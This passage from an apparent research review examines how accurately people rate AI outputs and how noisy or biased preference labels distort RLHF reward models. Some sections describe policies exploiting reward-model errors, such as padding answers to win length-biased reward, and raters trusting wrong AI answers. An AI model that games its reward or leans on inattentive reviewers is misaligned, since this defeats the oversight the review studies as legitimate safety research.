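In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four two-option questions, talked to GPT-3.5, and could then revise their answers. GPT-3.5 got three of each person's four questions right when the researchers asked it directly. Half the participants first read arguments that GPT-3.5 had written for both options. Accuracy rose from about 56% to 71% after the conversations, but participants would have scored 75% by adopting GPT-3.5's direct answers. Reading both arguments did not significantly improve overall accuracy. It did make participants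 more accurate when GPT-3.5 was wrong, although the researchers had not planned that analysis.

In the second experiment, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. They read an answer by GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time, and then did about 20 minutes of online research. Half of them also got a list of points to check, written by GPT-4. The group with the list was right 73% of the time, and the group without it 74%. Both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong. This still happened in the second wave of the experiment, when the researchers offered $15 for each correct answer.

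The spread of scores also suggests that people followed GPT-4. If everyone had an independent 74% chance of getting each question right, the standard deviation of their scores would be about 6 points. It was 6 in the group with the list but only 4 in the group without it, as one would expect if people in that group tended to get the same questions wrong. Ten other people who did the research without any AI help averaged 73%, but with a standard deviation of 12 points, and two of them beat all 106 people in the main experiment. This group is too small to show that the AI's answers lowered good researchers' scores, but the possibility is worth testing with more people.

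Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues with more optimistic results, in which people working with a model did better than either the model or people alone. On questions of factual knowledge, participants did better when they exchanged at most one message with the model. They may have answered the questions they already knew and followed the model on the rest. That strategy works as long as people know things the model doesn't, but it doesn't require them to be able to judge the model's arguments.

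These results don't directly contradict the gains that Saunders et al. and McAleese et al. report, because neither experiment gave people a list of flaws. Experts judged that only about 40% of GPT-4's suggested points were likely to help a non-expert. The arguments for both options in the first experiment were closer to a critique, since one of them always opposed GPT-3.5's own answer, and they helped where a critique should help. Still, people became more confident in wrong answers, which could also happen with critiques. A rater who trusts the critic may check whether its complaint contains something true but not whether that makes the output worse.

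### Reviewers who see the same findings

Assistance can also make rating faster without making it more accurate. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) had an AI system mark likely errors in translations before people reviewed them. The reviewers spent 31 seconds per error instead of 71. The quality of their ratings did not change, and there was little sign that they relied on the AI uncritically.

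Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide*, found a much larger effect on the verdicts themselves. Their company generates video advertisements, and its staff check each scene against photographs of the product. When reviewers were shown a list of possible faults from AI judges, a majority of them marked the product as wrong in 58% of scenes. Two reviewers who saw the same advertisements without the list marked the product as wrong in 26% of scenes on average. One of these two had reviewed the advertisements with the list two weeks earlier, and marked 57% of scenes as wrong with the list but 19% without it.

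The list also made reviewers agree more often. In scenes that more than one person reviewed with the list on screen, 90% of the product faults that the AI judge had not flagged were reported by only one reviewer, compared with 12% of those it had flagged. The list would raise agreement whether its flags were right or wrong, especially since reviewers could copy a flag into their own verdict with one click.

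To estimate how often the AI judge's flags were right, Agarwaal and colleagues had people who had not seen its output label 120 scenes from other advertisements. The judge flagged 26 of the 29 scenes these people considered faulty and 30 of the 91 they considered fine, so fewer than half of its flags were right by this standard. Reviewers in the main exercise accepted 75% of its flags, but the main set probably contained more faults, since the judge flagged 70% of scenes there, compared with 47% of the 120. If it caught real faults and raised false alarms at the same rates in both sets, about 65% of the scenes in the main set were faulty and 84% of its flags were right. The reviewers would then have accepted too few flags, although the results from the 120 scenes alone suggest they accepted too many.

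That estimate depends on labels from people who worked without the list. These people found faults in 24% of their scenes, close to the 26% that reviewers marked when they also worked without the list. If people tend to overlook such faults without the list, the labels will omit some of them too, and some of the judge's apparent false alarms were real faults. A better test would be to insert known faults into otherwise correct scenes, as McAleese and colleagues did with code.

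## How much time and attention raters give

A rater who approves a flawed output may have been unable to recognise the flaw or may not have looked closely enough, and the label is the same either way. If a rater examines the relevant passage with probability *a*, and recognises the flaw with probability *r* after examining it, the chance of catching the flaw is *a* × *r*. A skilled rater who examines 50% of passages and recognises 90% of the flaws in them catches 45% of all flaws, as does a diligent rater who examines 90% of passages but recognises only 50% of the flaws in them. Better pay or a slower pace might help the skilled rater, while the diligent one needs more expertise or a critique of the output.

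### How long rating takes

The time raters take is a rough guide to *a*. These are the times from the studies already described:

| Study | What the rater did | Time per item | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirchner and colleagues | Judged a solution to a school maths problem | 45 seconds | Limit |
| Wen and colleagues | Judged an answer about a long passage | 3 minutes | Limit, used in full |
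| Wen and colleagues | Judged a program | 10 minutes | Limit, with just over 9 minutes used on average |
| Hwang and colleagues | Read and ranked three research reports | 45–50 minutes | Average |
| McAleese and colleagues | Wrote a review of some code | About 50 minutes | Median |
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Graded professional deliverables | 109 minutes | Average |

Raters who spent a long time still often disagreed. The professionals who took 109 minutes agreed 70.8% of the time, and the experts who took 45–50 minutes agreed on 55.0% of pairs. The two studies count ties differently, so these figures don't show which group agreed more. The experts spent their 45–50 minutes on three reports, or 15 to 17 minutes each. Even at that pace, two rankings for each of 200 questions would take over 300 hours and cost about $10,000 at the average pay of $31 an hour.

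The 109 minutes come from monitoring software and cover only the first time an expert graded a particular task, when the request and files were new to them. Later gradings were probably quicker. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that GPT-5 finishes a task 90 times as fast as a professional, but that a professional who reviews GPT-5's work, and redoes it when it isn't good enough, is only 1.12 times as fast as one who works alone. People who use these models at work therefore have a strong incentive to cut the review short.

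More time doesn't always mean a more thorough search. The contractors in McAleese and colleagues' study took about 50 minutes and could run the code and look things up, but they still made few comments. The researchers thought this was the main reason the contractors missed bugs. The contractors may have stopped looking once they found something, or kept looking and found nothing else. The researchers formed their view by reading the reviews, which isn't enough to tell which happened.

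Saunders and colleagues offer better evidence of inattention. They set no time limit and asked contractors to spend long enough to cover every possible criticism at least 90% of the time. Yet contractors who saw a model's critiques listed about 50% more flaws than those who worked alone, in only slightly more time. The model had learned to write critiques from the same pool of contractors, so most of its points were probably the kind they could have found themselves. The researchers describe showing critiques as a way to make contractors more careful, but the critiques also saved some searching, so extra time might still have helped contractors who worked alone.

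Everyday feedback probably gets less attention than raters gave in most of these studies. Wen and colleagues paid raters $3 for a correct verdict on a reading question and $1.50 for a wrong one. They point out that developers often rely on anonymous, untrained users who may spend about a minute.

### Rare targets in visual search

Attention might also fall because the outputs are good. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for a target object in cluttered images and varied how often it was there. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to the summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that miss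 rates in later experiments reached 40% or more when 10% or fewer of the images contained a target.

The usual explanation distinguishes between sensitivity, how well a person can tell targets from everything else, and threshold, how much evidence they need before reporting one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, the threshold rose by 1.80 standard deviations on average, while sensitivity did not change measurably. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, so the average may be too high, but nearly all the evidence shows a rise. Professional screeners were no more resistant to this shift than novices.

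A higher threshold can even be sensible. Suppose that flawed outputs make a worse impression than sound ones by *d* times the rater's noise, and that a share π of outputs are flawed. A rater who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should report a flaw only when the impression exceeds that of a typical sound output by more than

*d*/2 + ln((1 − π)/π)/*d*.

The table shows what happens to such a rater when *d* is 2. The last column assumes that two raters' errors are independent.

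| Outputs with a flaw | Flaws missed | Sound outputs wrongly flagged | Correct verdicts | Agreement between two raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 16% | 84% | 73% |
| 10% | 54% | 2% | 93% | 92% |
| 2% | 83% | 0.2% | 98% | 99% |

The rater's ability to perceive flaws is the same in every row. Accuracy and agreement both rise as flaws become rarer, but in the bottom row the rater misses five flaws out of six. Kappa falls from 0.47 to about 0.11, but a researcher could easily attribute that drop to the base-rate effect.

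In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026), students sorted images of blood cells into cancerous and healthy, knowing what share were cancerous. When that share was 10%, they missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average. With majority voting, the miss rate rose as the researchers increased the number of votes from one to seven. Voting made the misses worse because the students shared the same error, since they all knew that cancerous cells were rare.

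### Wandering minds and shifting standards

Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute much of people's tendency to miss rare targets to lapses of attention. Their participants searched for a letter T among Ls 1,420 times. The T appeared in 10% of displays for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the searches, participants said whether they had been thinking about the task. They missed more targets when their minds had wandered, and most of the best-fitting statistical models included little or no separate effect of rarity. Dewis and colleagues still think rarity has some direct effect, because the models were hard to tell apart and decades of earlier work support such an effect.

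The study relied on people's own reports of mind wandering and did not control when it happened, so the causal claim is tentative. On displays with no target, people whose minds had wandered took slightly longer to answer correctly, which suggests that a slow rater may be either reading carefully or distracted.

Rarity can also push judgements in the opposite direction. When people sort items without feedback on whether they were right, they sometimes widen a category as its members become scarce, which psychologists call prevalence-induced concept change. In *How one block of trials influences the next*, volunteers who got feedback while judging images of skin lesions became more reluctant to report disease when it was rare. Without feedback, this effect disappeared and, if anything, slightly reversed. Caruso and colleagues likewise found a larger shift in studies that gave feedback after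 every search.

Raters of AI outputs usually don't learn whether each verdict was right, so as outputs improve, raters might miss more flaws or start to count trivial ones. The students in the blood-cell experiment also got no feedback during the main task, but the researchers had told them how rare the cancerous cells were. Raters' beliefs about how common flaws are may matter more than feedback itself.

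All of these experiments use images, so they apply to text only by analogy. A search usually involves one kind of target and takes seconds, while a report can be wrong in many ways and takes far longer to read. A pairwise comparison also has no "nothing there" answer, and a rater who becomes equally reluctant to report flaws in both outputs may still pick the same winner. The analogy works better for how long a person searches before giving up, which is set by a second threshold in the theory Caruso and colleagues describe. A rater who has found nothing wrong in the last thirty outputs may well give up sooner on the next.

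### Reviewers of AI-written code

The closest evidence from people who judge AI-written work comes from code review. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten changes that AI agents proposed to public software projects. Reviewers approved 30.1% of proposals in the earlier half of their reviews and 36.8% in the later half. They also made fewer comments on specific lines, averaging 1.01 per review in the first tenth of their reviews and 0.79 in the last tenth. Reviewers who became more willing to approve also tended to comment less.

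Yu and colleagues favour the explanation that reviewers got used to the agents and checked their work less carefully. Approval of human-written proposals in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June, so the reviewers did not become more lenient in general. The proposals also did not get shorter.

But the agents' developers updated them during the same months, and better code would get more approvals and fewer comments even from a reviewer who read every line. Yu and colleagues argue that a reviewer who had merely learned to trust an agent would keep inspecting its code as thoroughly. The number of comments is a poor measure of thoroughness, though, because it reflects the faults reviewers report rather than the lines they read. Yu and colleagues also found that approval rose more consistently with a reviewer's experience than with the date, but the two effects are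 hard to separate because each reviewer gains experience over time. They acknowledge that they had no direct measure of code quality, without which the data can't be used to distinguish declining attention from justified trust.

Reviewers' median response time rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Most of that delay was probably time in a queue, so it doesn't measure how long they spent reading.

### Fatigue, length and attention checks

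Longer texts and fatigue should both reduce the attention raters give each claim, but there is little direct evidence of this from rating studies. Krishna and colleagues' volunteers said that even paragraph-length answers took a lot of concentration. Saunders and colleagues chose passages of 2,048 to 3,840 tokens because they expected critiques to help more with longer text. Neither study measured how the number of missed flaws changes with length or over a working day.

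Many rating projects insert obviously faulty items to catch careless raters, but a rater who spots those may still not check a citation late in a long output.

Inserted items have had mixed results in visual search. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that they did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier test of seven remedies, including making people respond more slowly and having them search in pairs. The only one that worked was interrupting the search with bursts of frequent targets and giving feedback during them, but it also produced more false alarms.

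Raters seem to miss fewer faults when more of the check items inserted into their work contain one. In a field experiment on a medical labelling platform, Epping and colleagues kept the share of cancerous cells in the unlabelled images at 20%. Workers also labelled check images with known answers and got feedback on them. They missed fewer cancerous cells in the unlabelled images when half of the check images were cancerous than when 20% were. Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no also reduced misses. A developer who picks check items at random from a strong model's outputs and gives raters feedback on them may be training raters to expect no flaws.

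### Raters who ask an AI model

A rater can also save effort by pasting the outputs into a chatbot and submitting its answer. There is no good estimate of how many paid raters do this when they compare outputs. Raters who used the same model would probably agree more often and share its mistakes. They would also probably pass most attention checks, because a model can spot an obvious fault. Time logs wouldn't expose them if they waited before submitting. A better check would use items that popular models get wrong and careful people get right, since a rater who keeps repeating the models' mistakes has probably consulted one.

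A rater who hands the checking to a model may not get a full check either. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5.5 review AI-written drafts of company financial figures, using a tool that showed one line of a company's statement at a time. When the researchers told the model the true error rate, it checked more as that rate rose. At an error rate of 5%, the expected time lost was nearly the same with a full check (27 minutes) as with no check (30 minutes), and the model checked every line in 54% of cases. According to the paper, these results are not direct evidence about people.

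### An experiment on attention and output quality

No published study appears to have measured how raters' attention varies with output quality. Wen and colleagues recorded how much time and effort raters spent before and after the models were trained, but the models' correctness barely changed. Yu and colleagues followed people over time but did not know whether the code had improved.

*Counting the Bandages* set the error rate and counted the reviewer's checks, and a similar experiment could be run with human raters. Researchers would randomly assign raters to a stream in which either half or 5% of the outputs are flawed. They would plant the same flaws in the same outputs in both streams, so that a difference in the share of flaws caught could not come from one stream having subtler flaws. They would record how long raters took, which passages they opened, which sources they checked and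 which tests they ran. Some raters in each stream would be told the flaw rate and some would get feedback, because visual search studies suggest that both matter.

A separate group of raters would see only short passages, some with a planted flaw, and would be told to examine each one closely. The share of flaws they catch is an estimate of *r*, the chance of recognising a flaw once one has examined it. Dividing the catch rate in each stream by *r* gives an estimate of *a*, the chance that a rater examines the flaw at all. If *a* is lower in the stream with few flaws, raters are less attentive because the outputs are better.

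The main obstacle is rater time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 60% to 50%, researchers would need about 385 verdicts on planted flaws in each stream, even if every verdict were independent. At a flaw rate of 5%, raters would have to judge 7,700 outputs, which would take nearly 1,300 hours at ten minutes each. If the effect were as large as the one Wolfe and colleagues found, about 40 planted flaws and 800 outputs would be enough.

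## What noisy labels do to a reward model

Random mistakes in the labels mainly shrink the differences between a reward model's scores, while errors that raters share can reverse them. The size of these effects depends on how many labels are wrong and which pairs are mislabeled.

### Random flips

Suppose careful raters would prefer output *a* to output *b* with probability *P*, but a slip reverses each verdict with probability *e*. The records then show a win for *a* when raters prefer it and don't slip, or when they prefer *b* and do slip:

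recorded preference = (1 − *e*)*P* + *e*(1 − *P*) = *e* + (1 − 2*e*)*P*.

This is closer to 50% than *P* is, but on the same side of 50% as long as *e* is below 50%. The table shows the effect on scores when *e* is 20%.

| Lead in score without flips | Careful raters' preference | Recorded preference | Lead the model learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 57% | 0.30 |
| 1 | 73% | 64% | 0.57 |
| 2 | 88% | 73% | 0.99 |
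| 4 | 98% | 79% | 1.32 |

Label noise shrinks large reward leads the most. Even if every careful rater preferred an output, it would win only 80% of recorded comparisons, which corresponds to a lead of 1.39.

Uneven shrinking can change the order of outputs that raters never compare directly. Suppose *a* is 4 points better than *c*, and *b* is 3 points better than *c*. Raters compare *a* with *c*, but they compare *b* only with a fourth output, *d*, which is halfway between *b* and *c*. They also compare *d* with *c*. If 20% of the labels are flipped, the learned score of *a* is 1.32 above that of *c*, while the learned score of *b* is 1.61 above that of *c* (two steps of 0.80), so the reward model ranks *b* above *a*.

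If a developer knows *e*, the shrinking is reversible. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, show that a learned lead *D* corresponds to a true lead of

ln[(exp(*D*) − *k*) / (1 − *k* exp(*D*))], where *k* = *e*/(1 − *e*).

Recovering the lost precision takes more labels. For close pairs, the number needed rises by a factor of 1/(1 − 2*e*)², or about 2.8 when *e* is 20%.

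In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) randomly reversed between 10% and 50% of the training labels in the public comparisons that Bai and colleagues had collected, then trained two reward models, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters. The preferred answer's average lead in score halved when about 16% of labels were flipped for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. The formula predicts halving at 25% for close pairs and sooner for clear ones, so the larger model's lead shrank less than expected. Both models were trained for at most one pass through the data, so they may not have fully fitted the recorded preferences.

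The drop in accuracy understated the damage. With 10% of labels flipped, the smaller model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points, but it disagreed with the model trained on unaltered labels on 11% of test pairs. It must have switched from right to wrong on about 6% of pairs and from wrong to right on about 5%. The correlation between its scores and answer length also rose, from 0.16 with no added flips to 0.29 with 30%. Random noise can therefore make a model rely more on features that are easy to learn, even if the noise is unrelated to them.

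*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports a similar decline on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. Accuracy fell from 84.3% with no added noise to 80.4% when 25% of the labels were replaced with random ones, 75.7% when 50% were replaced, and 53.2% when all were. About half of random labels are correct by chance, so 50% random labels amount to roughly 25% flipped labels. Shifting the ratings made little difference to accuracy.

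### Errors that favour one feature

Suppose the shorter of two outputs is better and should lead by 0.5 points, so careful raters would choose it 62% of the time. If the actual raters favor length, and this adds 0.8 points to the longer output's score, the shorter output's lead becomes −0.3 and they choose it only 43% of the time. By the sample-size rule given earlier, about 350 verdicts would usually be enough to conclude, wrongly, that the longer output is better.

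Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, work through a case where stressful working conditions change what raters prefer. They have no direct evidence that this happens in preference rating, but their arithmetic applies to any bias that raters share. If the bias moves the preference between two equally good outputs from 50% to 53%, the reward model learns to score the favored output 0.12 higher, and collecting more labels does not remove this gap.

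Training the policy can magnify a small lead. In theory, the best policy under a drift penalty of weight λ multiplies the odds of the favoured output by exp(0.12/λ). With λ at 0.05, the value Stiennon and colleagues used, the odds rise about elevenfold, though a real policy may raise them less.

Shared conditions also reduce independent evidence. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and their labels have a correlation of 0.1 within each group, they provide only as much information as 48 independent raters. This makes an estimate less precise but, unlike the bias, doesn't shift it in either direction.

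A reward model can also favor a feature more than people do. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that a set of surface features correlated on average at +0.36 with reward models' preferences and −0.12 with human ones. The models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations. One likely cause is that these features were more common in the preferred outputs in the training data, so the models learned to reward them even where people would not.

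### Noise at the top of the range

If raters make more mistakes on better outputs, *e* rises with quality and the scores shrink most at the top. Every pair in this table deserves a lead of 1:

| Quality of the two outputs | Share of labels flipped | Recorded preference | Lead the model learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 71% | 0.89 |
| Middling | 20% | 64% | 0.57 |
| High | 40% | 55% | 0.19 |
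| Above the raters' ceiling | 50% | 50% | 0 |

If all scores shrank by the same factor, a developer could compensate. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Bias Substitution* that multiplying all scores by a constant has the same effect on training as dividing the drift penalty by it. But the scores shrink by different factors, so a constant large enough to restore the third row would raise the first from 0.89 to nearly 5. Training would then push the policy very hard away from poor outputs, but still wouldn't push it towards the better of two outputs above the ceiling.

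Small biases also matter more where the scores are close together. A bias of 0.12 is about 13% of a 0.89 lead but about 63% of a 0.19 lead.

Flat scores are not always a fault, since two equally good outputs should get equal scores.

Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) gives an early measurement of how well reward models judge close pairs. Raters chose the better answer in each pair and said how much better it was. The table shows how often each reward model agreed with the raters' choice on its own test set.

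| Rater's verdict on the preferred answer | Helpfulness model | Safety model |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better, or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |

The paper calls these figures accuracy, but they measure agreement with a rater. If the labels in the bottom row were right 60% of the time and errors were independent, a model that matched 54.7% of them would be right about 74% of the time, by the formula for two raters of unequal accuracy. If the labels were right only 55% of the time, the model would be right about 97% of the time. The low figures are therefore weak evidence that the models judged close pairs badly.

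The Llama 2 team thought the reward model's accuracy on clearly different answers mattered most for improving the policy. That was reasonable while the policy still wrote many plainly worse answers, but a stronger policy produces fewer pairs of answers that clearly differ in quality.

Wu also tested whether errors do more harm on close pairs. He reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest leads in one run, and on the 30% with the largest leads in another. Reversing the close pairs nearly destroyed the signal, and the smaller model then disagreed with the unaltered one on 40% of test pairs. It disagreed on 23% when he reversed the clearest pairs and on 20% when he reversed a random 30%.

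Wu's explanation is that close pairs have a disproportionate influence on what the model learns. That is doubtful, because standard training gives the most weight to labels that strongly contradict the model's current scores, as Wang and colleagues point out, so reversed clear pairs should have more influence than reversed close ones. The experiment also represents shared error better than it represents random noise, because it reversed every label on the close pairs, whereas raters who guessed would get half of them right.

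### Keeping or discarding disputed pairs

One response to noise is to train only on pairs that raters agree about. Gooding and Mansoor tested this with the Reddit comparisons from Stiennon and colleagues' project, using pairs that more than one person had judged. They made four training sets of 2,000 comparisons each: one with the highest agreement, one with the lowest, one with the same range of agreement as the original data, and one drawn at random. They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each set and tested all four models on 1,267 other comparisons.

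The low-agreement set produced the least accurate model by a clear margin, and the mixed set produced the most accurate. Gooding and Mansoor also compared the models' scores with expert ratings of news summaries from SummEval. The table gives rank correlations for the most accurate version of each model.

| Training set | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
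| Low agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| High agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Mixed agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

Gooding and Mansoor argue that a model learns superficial differences from easy pairs, so it needs some hard pairs too. The results for coherence and relevance fit this argument, but the high-agreement set did much better than the mixed one on factual consistency. This may be because raters readily agree when a summary invents something, which would make high-agreement pairs good for teaching accuracy.

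The mixed set's advantage is less certain than the low-agreement set's failure. The random set had a similar spread of agreement to the mixed set, so differences between the models trained on them could be chance. The test pairs were also a random sample, which favours models trained on a similar mix. Policies trained with the mixed set's reward model got the highest scores for word overlap with human summaries (ROUGE), but ROUGE matched raters no better than chance on summaries from Stiennon and colleagues' feedback-trained models.

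Stiennon and colleagues found that filtering the labels generally made their reward models less accurate. Labels that raters marked with low confidence were less useful than the others, but including them was still better than omitting them. Leaving out raters with poor agreement did not help either.

These findings are compatible with the failure of the low-agreement set. For a close pair, a label with a 35% chance of being wrong has about 9% of the information of a label that is never wrong, since (1 − 2 × 0.35)² is 0.09. Two thousand such labels are much less useful than two thousand better ones, but they still add a little to a larger set. A developer with a fixed budget should therefore avoid collecting mostly disputed pairs, but has less reason to delete those already collected.

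Dropping unreliable raters has a similar problem. In a data set of judgements about harmful content, Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistency varied continuously across raters, with no separate group of bad raters to remove. They propose giving less weight to inconsistent raters and items.

Removing a label helps if it is more likely to be wrong than right. This could explain why *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) reports, contrary to Stiennon and colleagues, that a reward model trained only on pairs classed as "robust" led to a better policy than one trained on all the pairs. The paper selected pairs by how they behaved during training, which may have identified reversed labels better than raters' confidence did.

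*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) goes further and reverses a label when two reward models both favor the other response. When people checked a sample, they agreed with 92% of the reversed labels and 86% of those left alone. When one older reward model was the only filter, they agreed with 57% of the reversed labels and 69% of the others. The combined filter evidently found many labels that people would reject, but human agreement can't show that it removed biases the checkers share. Filtering by agreement among raters has the same weakness, because it keeps pairs on which all the raters make the same mistake.

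### Methods for random noise

Wang and colleagues build the flip formula into training, so the model learns the unshrunk scores directly from noisy labels. Developers rarely know the flip rate, so the method treats it as a setting to tune. Wang and colleagues prove that setting it too high does no harm, but they assume that one output in each pair is certainly preferred. If careful raters would split 80–20 without making any slips, a developer who assumed 20% flips would mistake real disagreement for noise, and training would push the two scores apart without limit. This risk is greatest for strong outputs, where real disagreement is likely to be common.

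Other methods model disagreement among raters. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) trains on the share of raters who chose each output, and predicts an average score and a spread. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) predicts a distribution of scores, which is more likely to have several peaks when human raters disagree more. Such models can distinguish an output that divides raters from one that they all find mediocre. However, training or testing them requires several ratings per item, and if the raters share an error, the predicted distribution will be narrow and centered on the wrong score.

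### Methods for systematic errors

In *Learning Where It Matters*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) compared three forms of direct preference optimisation (DPO) under random label flips and under flips that made shorter answers look better. DPO trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model and derives a score from the policy's own probabilities. Dr. DPO is a version designed for noisy labels. GAPO, their own method, nudges the model in a direction that weakens its preferences and gives less weight to pairs whose lead then falls sharply. The table shows accuracy in per cent on test comparisons.

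| Method | No added flips | 20% random | 40% random | 20% by length | 40% by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.3 | 62.9 | 57.0 | 54.3 | 52.0 |
| Dr. DPO | 66.2 | 64.2 | 58.8 | 49.2 | 44.9 |
| GAPO | 66.8 | 64.9 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 52.0 |

Dr. DPO did better than ordinary DPO under random flips but fell below chance when the flips depended on length. GAPO held up better with 20% of labels flipped, but with 40% flipped it did no better than ordinary DPO. GAPO's weights only roughly indicate which labels are wrong. In a test with 20% random flips, 30.1% of labels were flipped in the lowest-weighted fifth of pairs, so most of the labels it discounted were correct.

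*When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) estimates how likely each pair's label is to be flipped, using features such as the pair's length. With 40% simulated flips, this method was right on 70.8% of test pairs in one data set, while a correction that assumes a fixed flip rate was right on 47.7%. However, the simulation suited the method, because the flips depended on measurable features of the pair and the method received some of the same kinds of feature. Its length features were the average length of the two answers and the size of the difference, which don't record which answer is longer. The method can therefore learn that raters struggle with certain pairs, but these features don't directly represent a preference for longer answers.

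Outside information can help identify such a taste. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) uses small sets of examples chosen to represent concise or less flattering answers, and estimates how much each training label shifts the reward model away from those examples. People then judged the 100 most suspect pairs without seeing the original labels. In the pairs flagged for length, the originally preferred answer often contained factual errors that the rejected one did not. Some of the judges had co-written the paper, so an independent check would be stronger evidence.

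A developer who finds a bias still has to decide how much of it to remove. For example, *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) acknowledges that some of the preference for longer responses may be legitimate.

Removing one bias can also strengthen another. Lamparth and colleagues subtracted a length penalty from a reward model's scores and trained a small language model on the result. The language model's answers became shorter, but it expressed more confidence and got fewer open-ended factual questions right. Without the penalty, training changed neither its confidence nor its accuracy.

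They prove that scores on a fixed set of test outputs can't distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the bias elsewhere, even if the developer knows the true quality of every test output. They reviewed 30 published corrections and found that none was reported with enough evidence to tell which had happened. They recommend using the corrected scores to train a policy or select outputs, then checking the resulting outputs for correctness, length, confidence and flattery.

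## Reward models scoring outputs better than those they learned from

Training pushes a policy towards outputs that score higher than those the reward model learned from. If it works, some of these outputs are better than any that raters compared. The reward model scores these too, but it learned from a range of quality where human labels still correctly separate better from worse. Outside that range, its scores may or may not track quality, and it is impossible to tell which from the scores alone.

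### Where anchoring can fail

Three levels of output quality matter when a reward model scores outputs better than those it learned from. The first is the quality of the best outputs that raters compared. The second is the level above which raters' labels are close to random. The third is the level at which raters start to systematically prefer the worse output, perhaps because its mistakes are well hidden. These levels can come in any order. A weak policy's best outputs may be far below the level where labels become close to random, and raters can believe a confident falsehood in an answer whose other flaws they see easily.

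A reward model can correctly rank outputs that are better than any in its training data, and better than raters can reliably judge, if it has learned the right dimension of quality. Suppose raters compare ten-line proofs, which they can check, and choose the one with fewer invalid steps. A reward model built on a strong language model may already represent whether a step is valid, so the labels only have to teach it to score proofs by validity. It could then rank forty-line proofs that no rater can follow. It could even rank correctly in the misleading range, as long as nobody trains it on raters' verdicts there.

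A reward model can also fail before it reaches any of these limits if it learned a feature that was only correlated with quality. The two reward models in the table learned from answers of 100 to 300 words, in which each extra 100 words added one useful point.

| Answer | Useful points | Score if the model learned to count points | Score if the model learned length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 words, in the data | 1 | 1 | 1 |
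| 200 words, in the data | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 300 words, in the data | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 300 words, tightly written | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| 600 words, padded | 2 | 2 | 6 |

The two reward models prefer the same answer in every comparison in the data, but a policy trained against the one that learned to reward length would learn to pad. Its padded answers would be no better than those in the data, and any rater would see that. An output can therefore differ from a reward model's training data without being especially good.

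Real reward models have faults of this kind. When people improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the shorter version 76% of the time. The larger reward model of Stiennon and colleagues preferred it only 63% or 66% of the time (the paper gives both figures). In 42% of cases, that model also preferred a post's title written twice to the same title written once.

Bai and colleagues tested a reward model on pairs of answers written to check for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. It chose correctly on 86% of them, compared with a reported human average of 75%, but it was confidently wrong on three. In all three, one answer was an admission of ignorance and the other was polished but misleading. In the worst case, the model strongly preferred an account of US presidential elections that gave the number of electors as 270, the number needed to win, instead of 538. The reward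 model may have done so badly because it had learned only from text written by models, and the researchers had written this answer themselves. A careful rater would have caught the error by looking up the number.

### Calibration on familiar outputs

The logistic curve closely fit crowdworkers' choices, which means that reward models trained only on helpfulness were well calibrated. Those trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness were slightly underconfident. Bai and colleagues concluded that a policy's reward should predict how often people will prefer its answers, provided the scores stay in the range the team had checked, but training is meant to push scores outside that range.

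In one experiment, researchers split their comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained a policy with one model supplying the reward and used the other only to score the policy's answers. The two models' scores agreed closely at first, but after about 150,000 training samples, the model that supplied the reward gave higher scores than the other. The policy had apparently begun to exploit errors specific to that model. Larger reward models were less prone to this than smaller ones.

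Like agreement between two raters, this test can't detect errors that both share. Both reward models learned from the same pool of crowdworkers, so if the crowdworkers liked answers with impressive but dead web addresses, both models would score those answers higher. Bai and colleagues call the experiments inconclusive for this reason.

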